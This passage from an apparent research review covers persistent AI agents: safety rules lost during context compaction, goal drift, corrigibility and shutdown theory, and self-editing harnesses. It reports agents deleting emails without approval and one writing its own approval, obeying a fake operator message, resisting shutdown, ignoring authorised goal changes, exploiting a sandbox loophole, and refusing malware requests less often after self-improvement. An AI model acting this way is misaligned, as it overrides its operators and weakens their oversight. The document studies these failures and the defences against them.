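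The model that writes the summary matters more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. It obeyed the rules throughout a long, uncompacted context, so length alone does not explain the violations. Some operators save money by having a cheaper model write the summaries. Salle and colleagues found that this lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not affect Opus 4.6's. Chen's results suggest that operators should also check whether the cheaper model's summaries preserve the rules.

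Ying and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, removed the constraints directly, without using a summariser. Five models carried out legitimate tasks in simulations of 16 kinds of work, from sorting email to running databases, over 1,800 runs. The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether it could still see its constraints, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. They counted a violation only if the agent changed something it had no authority to change.

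When the forbidden action was possible, agents took it in 55% of runs if they couldn't see their constraints and in 9.33% if they could. Pressure to finish made much less difference. The experimenters then tried ten new kinds of work, always under pressure and with the forbidden action available. The violation rate was 62% when agents couldn't see the constraints and 0% when they could.

In a final comparison, the experimenters shortened the context, keeping the constraints in some runs and omitting them in others. There were no violations when the constraints were kept, the same as with the full context, but there were violations in 87% of runs when they were omitted. This is good evidence that shortening does no harm as long as the constraints are kept. The 87% is on the high side, because the comparison used four kinds of work that had already produced some of the highest violation rates.

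| Test | How the rule went missing | Violations with the rule present | Violations with the rule missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox clean-up, one model | The summary omitted it | 8% of 25 sessions | 37% of 75 sessions |
| Company and safety rules, five models | The summary omitted it | 0% of 90 episodes | 38% of 315 episodes |
| Ten kinds of work, five models | The experimenters removed it | 0% of 250 runs | 62% of 250 runs |
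| Four of those ten | The experimenters removed it | 0% of 200 runs | 87% of 100 runs |

In some episodes in the second row, from Chen, the agent had read text designed to push the rule out of the summary. The risk in real use is roughly the chance that a rule disappears multiplied by the chance that the agent then does what the rule forbade. In the inbox experiment, that was 75% × 37%, or about 28%, and the two sessions in which the agent broke a surviving rule make up the rest of the 30%. Ying and colleagues set the first chance to 100%, so their figures measure only the second.

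### What happens over five rounds

A persistent agent will compact its context many times. To see how losses build up, Zerhoudi and colleagues took the instruction files of 20 coding agents from public software projects and compacted each file five times, halving the text each time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction command from Claude Code, 53% of the safety rules remained after the first round and 10% after all five.

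If every round had kept 53% of the rules left by the previous one, as the first round did, about 4% (0.53⁵) would have survived all five, but the measured figure was 10%. Rounds two to five together kept 19% (0.10/0.53) of the rules that survived the first. That is about 66% per round on average, so the later rounds lost proportionally less than the first.

The simplest explanation is that some rules are easier to lose than others. Suppose half of them have a 72% chance of surviving each round and the other half have a 34% chance. On average, 53% of the rules survive the first round. After five rounds, 19% of the durable half (0.72⁵) and less than 0.5% of the fragile half remain, which is 9.9% of all the rules. Nearly all the survivors belong to the durable half, but no individual rule has become safer.

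The rules against cheating in Salle and colleagues' study disappeared in a similar pattern. About 69% of them survived in the first summary and 36% in the tenth. If every summary had kept only 69% of the rules left in the previous one, under 3% would have remained by the tenth. The models partly explain why rules survived, since Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

Part of the fall over five rounds also comes from lack of space. Each round halves the text, so deleting lines at random would keep about 50% of the rules after one round and 3% after five. Sonnet kept 53% in the first round, barely better than random deletion, despite instructions to keep every safety rule word for word. A single cut to a tenth of the original length kept 24%. The experiment also cut off any summary that ran over its limit, so a rule near the end counted as lost. A working agent takes in new text between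 compactions and its summary doesn't keep halving, so the 10% figure illustrates the risk of repeated compaction but isn't a forecast. The paper also reports the first round inconsistently, giving 45% to 53% in its main results but 19% to 42% for four model families in its limitations section.

If fragile rules do go first, the best time to check for losses is straight after the first compaction. A stable count of rules later on wouldn't rule out earlier losses. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that a rule's wording can make it fragile. In a medical test, Sonnet's losses were concentrated among warnings written as plain statements of fact. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must not", so it reads like background information, although it rules out a whole class of drugs.

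### Putting the rules back

Telling the summariser to keep the rules isn't enough. OpenClaw's summary prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, but its summaries still lost the rule in three quarters of the rebuilt inbox sessions. Wang and colleagues edited another prompt to explicitly order the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint, but its summaries of long chat conversations still kept fewer than 40% of them.

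Storing the rules outside the text that the harness summarises works much better. In simplified form, a harness that does this and then checks the result looks like this:

```
after every user message:
    rules = rules + any new standing rule in the message

when the context is nearly full:
    summary = summarise(context)
    context = system prompt + summary + rules
    for each rule in rules:
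        if the rule is missing from context:
            restore it, or stop if there is no room
```

Chen copied the rules back word for word after each compaction and called this constraint pinning. The rules took up about 47 tokens. Violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models, and the agents did not become overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of permitted requests with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

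Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can extract and quote, so it can't protect one that the user merely implied. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a register, which the harness added after the summary. The register held 90% to 95% of the rules. To test the effect on behaviour, they asked a model to choose between a response that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, little better than chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the register.

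Zerhoudi and colleagues added the check after compaction. Their system labels each line of the agent's instructions, keeps safety rules and procedures intact, and shortens or drops the rest. It then searches the result for each rule's key phrase, restores any missing rules, and reports the result as unsafe if the rules don't fit. It kept 96% of the rules over five rounds, while Sonnet kept 10%. The check matters most when rules make up a large share of the text. In those cases, versions without it appeared to keep everything but dropped 57% of the rules on average.

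The 96% counts only sentences that the system had labelled as rules, so it leaves out any rules the system missed. When the experimenters wrote rules as commands, GPT-5.4-mini recognised all of them, but it recognised only 62% when the same rules were written as statements of fact. Asking instead whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe raised the 62% to 90%. In the medical test, which had 200 scenarios, the system preserved 95.5% of the constraints and Sonnet's ordinary summaries preserved 81%. Simply keeping the first part of the text preserved 93.5%, so the system showed no clear advantage over that method in this test.

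An agent can still break a rule that has been restored to its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the approval rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions in the inbox experiment fell from 30 to 13. One agent wrote a statement of approval itself and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The harness should withhold any tool whose action can't be undone until a person approves.

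A fake message can also lead the agent to break a pinned rule. When Chen inserted a message that claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement that no message could override the rules only reduced this to 10%, because the model still had to judge from text alone who was speaking. Rules can also persist after the operator has really cancelled them. The register that Wang and colleagues describe adds rules and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing rules. If Yue had eventually told her agent to go ahead, such a register would have restored her earlier instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", at the next compaction.

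Rules in a file on disk are safe only if the harness keeps reloading them. In Chen's tests, compaction did not weaken a rule in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, because the harness sent the prompt again in full. When the agent had loaded the rule into the conversation from a memory entry, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points, almost as much as for a rule the user had typed in the chat. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had saved the approval rule to its memory as a hard rule. That would help only if OpenClaw reloaded the rule after every compaction and the agent, which can edit its own files, left the rule in place.

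## How goals drift, and how to judge a revised goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal, although the goal's wording stays the same and the record contains no decision to change it. Drift is harder to see than a rewrite of a standing goal in the agent's records, where the operator can compare the new wording with the old. An agent may drift because a summary dropped one of its rules, but it can also drift while it still has access to the full goal. To detect drift, someone has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions.

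### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new share prices and used tools to buy and sell. Its system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every stock fitted either that goal or a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

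In one version, the agent received messages for 30 quarters that pushed it towards the competing goal. They included emailed complaints from stakeholders, news articles praising rival funds, and distracting technical questions. Once the agent had bought the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

In another version, the system prompt told an agent with the emissions goal to pursue profit until the fund passed a certain size, then to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the agent then had ten more to switch back. A further version combined the profit phase with the pressure.

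Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure or detour. They calculated two scores:

```
aligned share  = money invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal
                 / money available to invest
leftover share = value of stocks that fit the temporary goal
                 / value of the whole portfolio at the end

drift through action   = aligned share in baseline run - aligned share in test run
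drift through inaction = leftover share in test run - leftover share in baseline run

(a negative result counts as 0)
```

If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If high-emission stocks still make up 50% of the portfolio after a detour, but only 10% in the baseline run, drift through inaction is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

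The four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their scores for action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make profits. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

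The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift after a detour. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its detour runs. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones. A persistent agent could easily make the same mistake by returning to its main goal but leaving a side project's scheduled jobs running.

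### Copying its own past

The detour might have caused drift simply by putting more text between the goal and the agent's later decisions. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell substantially on all but one measure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, but these collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

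Imitation is a more likely explanation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and after a long detour the context contains dozens of examples of the agent buying for profit. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and found that drift scores rose with the number of strings. But an agent that copies gibberish can't use its trading tools, so it gets a high score without adopting the competing goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

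The experimenters also had models continue each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own detours, but it did after GPT-4o mini's. These differences were usually not significant, but they raised the possibility that a reliable model could pick up drift from a less reliable one.

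Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models. They used a score that describes the portfolio at one moment, so that an agent can recover fully from an earlier mistake:

```
drift = 0.5 - 0.5 × (money in aligned stocks - money in misaligned stocks)
                    / total budget
```

An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If it then moves everything into the right stocks, it scores zero.

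The newer models barely drifted from a goal of maximising profit during 30 quarters of pressure to put the environment first. They included GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-235B. The experimenters then gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift and generally made it worse. Versions that reason before they answer did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

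The result was worse when the transcript included a 32-quarter detour. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most other models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Asking such an agent to state its goal would therefore not reveal the problem.

This matters for a persistent agent because it reads its own past at every run. A small departure from the goal in one run becomes an example for the next, and the agent may soon have several examples to copy. Operators can also recreate the handover experiment by accident. They usually keep an agent's memory when they upgrade it to a better model, and if they run the overnight heartbeats on a cheap model, the stronger model that takes over in the morning gets its transcript. A new model is probably safer with a fresh context and a short statement of the goal, although it then loses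 useful history.

Agents do not always inherit drift. Menon and colleagues repeated the handover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to sort a queue of patients, and most models recovered well. They suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than trading does. The models they tested were at least about a year old by the end of 2026, so the list of those that resist drift has probably changed.

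*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning to notice and correct drift during the work. Drift is hard to notice because each step can look reasonable by itself. The supervising agent also needs a standard to judge drift against, and the emergency room example shows why the assigned goal may be a poor one. The agent there was told to put insured patients first, but it also received messages urging it to treat the most serious cases first. Each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Moving a dying, uninsured patient to the front raised the drift score. The score accurately measured departure from the instruction, but not whether the departure was an improvement.

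### Judging a change by the old goal or the new one

An agent that can revise its goals needs a way to decide whether a revision is worthwhile. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system will protect its goals from change, because they determine all its future behaviour and changing them would usually make it worse at achieving its current goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and accepts a malicious suggestion to burn them, after which it would work against everything it had previously valued.

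Omohundro allowed for three unusual exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting a stored value to be zero. It might delete part of a very large goal description to save space. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and reveal that desire to deter attacks.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their mathematical model, an agent has a utility function that scores each possible course of events, and any action may also replace that function. They compared three ways the agent could choose its actions.

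Suppose the agent that maintains a software repository has the goal "fix a bug every night" and expects to succeed on six of the next ten nights. It could change its goal to "write a progress note every night", which it would achieve on all ten nights, but it would then fix only one bug in that time.

| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
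| By its present goal, expecting its behaviour to change | 6 | 1 | Keep |
| By whichever goal it will have later | 6 | 10 | Change |
| By its present goal, but expecting to behave as before | 6 | 6 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent in the top row, which they call realistic, starts with an optimal way of acting, any later changes it makes to itself are harmless by the standard of its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The newer proof also covers changes that bring neither gain nor loss.

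The agent in the middle row is hedonistic, because it wants a high score under whatever goal it ends up with. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to the maximum, which leaves it no reason to play chess well. The agent in the bottom row is ignorant of how a new goal would affect its behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident.

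Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. An agent that has dropped the goal of fixing bugs, for example, doesn't fail by its own standards when it leaves them unfixed. This is a good objection to calling the change irrational. The realistic agent can still compare six bugs with one beforehand and keep its goal, but a designer shouldn't count on rationality alone to keep a goal in place.

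### When the agent protects a mistake

Suppose the maintainer wrote the original goal badly, as "close as many bug reports as possible". The agent closes ten reports a week, most without fixing anything. The maintainer wants to change the goal to "fix the bugs that users report", which would cut the number of closed reports to six. A realistic agent would judge the change by its present goal, under which ten is better than six, so it would prefer to stop the maintainer from correcting the mistake. This is the same reasoning that protected it from an absurdly easy goal.

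In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent that would accept such a correction. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports that they have broken. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it creates other agents or changes itself.

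Simply adding a penalty for deception is unlikely to work. The agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to find out what gives people inner satisfaction and provide it. It might conclude that the answer is drugs, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from giving them to people.

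They studied a simpler version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent gets one kind of reward for its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. An obvious remedy is to add a payment that makes the two outcomes equally valuable:

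```
payment = expected value of normal work if nobody presses the button
          - expected value of shutting down if somebody does
```

The agent then gains nothing by preventing an ordinary press of the button, but awarding it points for being shut down creates new problems. Suppose the agent will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the formula values normal work at 10 points and gives the agent the same amount for being shut down. Building the arm raises the agent's expected score to 10 points, so it builds the arm. The agent also has no reason to give the agents it creates a working shutdown button.

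*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a later approach that trains agents not to care how long they operate. In a small grid world, the agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps. The trained agent presses the button about half the time, even when the extra steps would let it collect far more coins. Indifference to being stopped therefore has a drawback, because an agent may have good reason to keep working. Thorstad argues that designers should establish how serious resistance to shutdown is before they decide whether to accept this drawback.

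Making an agent easier to correct can also make it easier for others to mislead. An agent that changes its goals too readily will follow instructions in a stranger's email or repeat its own earlier mistakes, while one that holds on to them too firmly will keep closing bug reports after the maintainer has explained the mistake. Training an agent to be more stable or more flexible in general reduces one of these faults but worsens the other, so the agent has to respond differently depending on who wants the change and why.

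### How well the theory fits language models

The theory describes an agent that has a definite measure of value, foresees the results of its choices and picks the best option. Everitt and colleagues present perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems may approach. Training, prompts and earlier steps can pull today's agents towards different goals, so these agents have no single measure of value, and editing a goal file does not change their training.

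Omohundro's general argument that agents will protect their goals is weaker than it first appears, even for idealised agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards some choices but not guaranteed to make any particular one. One of these biases is towards keeping its desires, which supports a weaker version of Omohundro's conclusion. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals, including respecting people's wishes, and that this goal could outweigh protecting the others.

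An agent could prefer to continue its work but still prefer to stop when its operator asks. Thorstad's dog, similarly, would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but would rather drop it when Thorstad asks. The request also gives the agent evidence that it should stop, because people seldom interrupt useful work for no reason. This argument assumes that the agent cares about the operator's wishes or can learn from them, which a designer would have to show.

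Experiments on shutdown give mixed evidence about whether models try to preserve themselves. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through maths problems until a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by a team at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Most of this resistance looks more like determination to finish a task under unclear instructions than like self-preservation. That explanation fits Grok 4 less well, because a clear request to comply had much less effect on it.

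The best evidence on changing goals is another test by Menon and colleagues. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, although an agent that protected its goal perfectly might have resisted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

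Qwen3 thus failed in two opposite ways. It adopted an unauthorised goal when it inherited GPT-4o mini's transcript, and it ignored an authorised change of goal when the transcript was its own. In both cases it continued the behaviour in its context. Imitation may not be the whole explanation, because the new system prompt came with messages pushing for profit, but it accounts for both results without assuming that the model was protecting a goal.

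For current agents, imitation and unclear instructions are therefore more likely causes of trouble. But agents could still protect their goals deliberately. Arike and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. As agents get better at predicting how an edit would affect their later behaviour, they will come closer to meeting the conditions of Everitt's theorem.

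### Every goal passes its own test

The theory is already useful for designing a harness, because a harness can recreate the hedonistic agent by accident. Suppose an agent may edit its goal file, and each night a judge model checks whether its work meets the goals in that file. The agent replaces "fix a bug every night" with "write a progress note every night". The judge reads the new goal, finds a note and reports success. Neither model has been dishonest, but the check no longer shows whether the agent is fixing bugs.

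The same thing happens with any pair of goals. If an agent is about equally competent at pursuing goals A and B, then:

```
judged by A:  pursuing A scores at least as well as pursuing B
judged by B:  pursuing B scores at least as well as pursuing A
```

A revised goal always passes when it is judged by the revised standard. The old standard would rule out nearly every change, including a maintainer's correction, so neither test shows whether the revision was a good idea.

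Freezing all goals would avoid the problem but preserve every mistake in the first instructions. Soares and colleagues note that as goals get more complex, programmers become less likely to specify them correctly at the first attempt. They mention an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions met the specification in a way the experimenters hadn't intended, by turning the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

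Good instructions also go out of date. A maintainer may tell an agent to keep a program compatible with an old operating system that nobody uses two years later. If the agent can't raise the issue, it will keep doing useless work. The agent is often well placed to notice the change because it sees every test and bug report. This is a strong reason to let it propose a new goal, but a weaker reason to let it approve that goal itself.

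### Something to hold the goal against

An operator needs a standard that does not change whenever the agent edits its goal. The drift scores use the original instruction, which is easy to store and compare with later behaviour but may be mistaken or obsolete. Recording the reason for the goal helps. If the maintainer writes "keep tests covering 90% of the code, so that fewer faults reach users", the operator can judge a proposal to test only payments by how many faults reach users. The reason may also need revision one day, and recording a further reason behind it only postpones the problem, so at some point a person has to decide whether it still holds.

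The operator's present wishes are more up to date. They can correct a badly written goal and take account of things nobody expected. But the agent has to find out what they are, and it can influence them. An operator who knows the project mainly through the agent's reports may come to want whatever those reports recommend, even if the agent never tries to manipulate anyone.

The agent also has to recognise who is speaking for the operator. In one test by Menon and colleagues, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, then a user message told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Either response could be right, depending on whether the user has the authority to change the goal. The harness should settle this by checking the sender's identity.

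A rule that the agent can't edit avoids that difficulty, but the agent may still disobey it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming requests and a rule that stayed in the system prompt throughout. In one test, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. Comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs.

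Agents more readily broke rules that conflicted with values they had probably learned in training, such as security and privacy. Some of these violations made the program safer, but the operator can't rely on them, because an attacker who can add comments to the code could invent a security problem to make the agent ignore a legitimate rule. The violations don't always favour safety either. Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule in response to comments that personal data would be more useful. A rule that the harness enforces by blocking an action is much harder to break, but few goals can be written as a list of forbidden actions.

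The last option is to let every standing goal expire unless a person renews it. This catches outdated goals and gives the operator a regular chance to refuse a revision. Reviewing each renewal takes time, though, so a busy operator may approve whatever the agent sends.

Small revisions can get past a careful reviewer. Suppose the agent replaces a random 5% of its priorities each week, and the reviewer would object to a 10% change. The reviewer would not object in any week, but after 20 weeks only about 36% of the original priorities would remain (0.95²⁰). The reviewer should therefore see the original goal beside the proposed one, with the reason for each change since. The reviewer should also see a sample of the agent's actions, because most of the models that inherited a detour could identify the right goal while still holding the wrong stocks.

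The harness also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't reply. If the agent continues, the renewal date has no effect, but if it stops, a reviewer's week off could halt work that people depend on. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue routine work under the last goal a person approved and hold any proposed revision until the reviewer replies.

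## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

An agent may be able to rewrite more than its standing goal. An OpenClaw agent can edit the text files that its harness loads at the start of a session, and a Headlong agent can edit the harness itself. Developers allow this so that an agent can correct its own instructions without waiting for a person. But the agent may make a bad edit, and every later run then starts with that mistake.

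### Six things an agent can change

The table lists edits roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. A skill is a saved procedure or program that the agent can reuse. An identity file is a text file, loaded at every run, that describes who the agent is and how it should behave. The weights are the model's internal numbers, set during training.

| What changes | When it takes effect | How to undo it | Who would notice |
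|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | When the harness loads the note or a search finds it | Delete the note | Usually nobody, unless a person reads the notes |
| Checklist | At the next heartbeat | Restore the old list | The operator, from unfamiliar tasks or a larger bill |
| Skills | The next time the agent uses the skill | Remove the skill and check its earlier output | Anyone who tests the skill |
| Identity file | At the start of the next run | Restore the old file | Anyone who compares versions or deals with the agent |
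| Harness code | When the changed program next runs | Restore the old code, from outside if the harness no longer starts | Code reviewers and automatic tests |
| Model weights | When the harness loads the new model | Load a saved copy of the old model | Only people who test the agent's behaviour |

Most agents call a company's model over the internet, so they can rewrite their instructions and harness code but not the model's weights.

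Restoring a file is easier than undoing its effects. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rates each layer of an agent from 0 to 1 on four properties and combines them into a score for how hard the layer is to oversee:

```
score = rate of change × influence on behaviour × (1 - ease of reverting)
        / (visibility + 0.05)

identity file: 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 0.02
memory:        0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61
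weights:       0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20 = 0.90
```

Tallam chose these ratings to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. They do correct the impression the table could give that notes are easy to oversee. A single note is the easiest thing to delete, but an agent may hold thousands, and a person reading them can't tell which ones are shaping its decisions. An identity file also changes often, but it is easier to check because it fits on a page.

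### What self-editing gains

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, gave agents a deliberately sparse harness and let them improve it. The same model did the tasks and proposed the edits, and its weights never changed. In simplified form, the procedure was:

```
repeat for several rounds:
    run the agent on the practice tasks and the hidden tasks
    group its failures on the practice tasks by cause
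    ask the same model for several small, different edits
    for each edit:
        run the edited agent on both sets of tasks
        accept the edit if neither score falls and at least one rises
    merge the accepted edits into the harness
```

The model saw its failures on the practice tasks but nothing from the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, which covered terminal commands, software repair and errands across several apps. The pass rate rose in all nine combinations. GLM-5 had both the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on the app errands, and the smallest, from 52.0% to 55.5% on software repair.

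The edits were mundane. MiniMax M2.5 had sometimes explored at length and finished without producing the required file. Its revised instructions were to create a first version early, and a new rule interrupted it after 50 tool messages with advice to stop repeating itself. Qwen3.5 added an instruction not to retry a failed command unchanged.

The hidden tasks are a weaker test than they seem, because they were also used to decide which edits to keep. Edits that lowered the hidden score were rejected, but an edit could pass by raising it through luck. On software repair, GLM-5's hidden score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts (two at each of 33 tasks). A third set of tasks that played no part in the selection would have been a more reliable test. Luck can't explain the largest gains, such as GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on the hidden app errands, though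 a competent engineer might have found many of the same improvements to such a bare harness.

An agent can run every edit through a set of tests only if it can restart the tasks. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent edit itself during a single long game of Pokémon. At regular intervals, the model reread its recent moves and looked for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, then rewrote its prompt, its skills, its memory and its instructions for helper agents. The edits took effect untested at the next step.

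With the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-editing agent reached every milestone in Pokémon Emerald at a median cost of $130. The same model with a minimal, fixed harness reached 98% of them for $215, so the benefit of self-editing was mainly a cost about 40% lower. Gemini Flash gained little, and its results varied widely between runs. Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three, reached 20% of the milestones with the fixed harness and 13% or less when it edited itself. A model that misdiagnoses its failures writes bad advice and then follows it, so moving a self-editing agent to a cheaper model may reduce performance more than the difference in ability alone would.

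An agent that edits itself can also turn a flaw in its harness into a permanent ability. In an earlier Pokémon project that Karten and colleagues describe, the model's scripts ran in a closed environment, but the model found a loophole that let them press the game's buttons. It used the loophole to build a general tool for pressing sequences of buttons. This was harmless and even useful in a game, but an agent with access to a company's systems could save a way around a restriction just as easily.

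### An edit that helps one task and harms another

These agents practised on one kind of task at a time, but a persistent agent's work changes from month to month. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of tasks in blocks of 50. The blocks differed in subject, the right way to respond or the whole environment, and nobody told the agents when one ended. After each block, the researchers tested the agents on every kind of task in the series.

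They compared three methods of self-editing. The figures are percentage points, averaged over four series.

| Method | What the agent edits | Gain on a task just after practising it | Loss on tasks while practising others | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | A searchable store of lessons | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | A strategy section in its prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory, skills and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

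The last column isn't the difference between the two before it, because the losses include temporary ones and practice on one task sometimes helps with another. All three methods improved the agent on average, but by only a few points.

The clearest loss came from two kinds of request that looked almost the same. In one block, users left out information the agent needed, so it had to ask for it. In the next, users supplied everything and the scoring penalised needless questions. After the first block, the Meta-Harness agent asked for clarification in 60.8% of the test conversations that called for it. During the second, it replaced the advice about asking in its prompt, memory and skills with instructions to act immediately. The rate fell to 8.5%, and its accuracy on those requests fell by 10.2 points.

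Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it improves the agent's score, much as Self-Harness does. This edit passed because the test covered only the current kind of task. The test still limited the losses, which grew from 0.5 to 5.5 points in one series and from 0.3 to 3.1 in another when Chen and colleagues removed it. But an agent that passes such a test may have lost something valuable that nobody thought to test, such as the habit of asking before it acts.

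Storing lessons separately avoids overwriting them, but the agent has to find the right one. By the end of the series with the two similar kinds of request, ReasoningBank's search returned a lesson from the wrong kind of request in 52% of the conversations where the agent should have asked. No similarity threshold could have separated the two kinds, because users phrased them almost identically.

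One remedy is to keep testing old abilities. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats everything editable in the harness as a single state and checks what the agent retains across accepted updates. This requires more testing with every new kind of work the agent takes on. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) instead revises stored lessons based on how well they later helped the agent. This could catch a lesson that was too general from the start, but not one that harms a task the agent hasn't met again.

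### Improvements that make an agent less safe

Most self-improvement methods aim to make agents better at ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what else changes when these methods succeed. They looked at an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights.

In an experiment on agent memory, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds repairing ordinary software faults and wrote down strategies based on that experience. The experimenters then asked it to write malicious programs. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before it had any strategies to read. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

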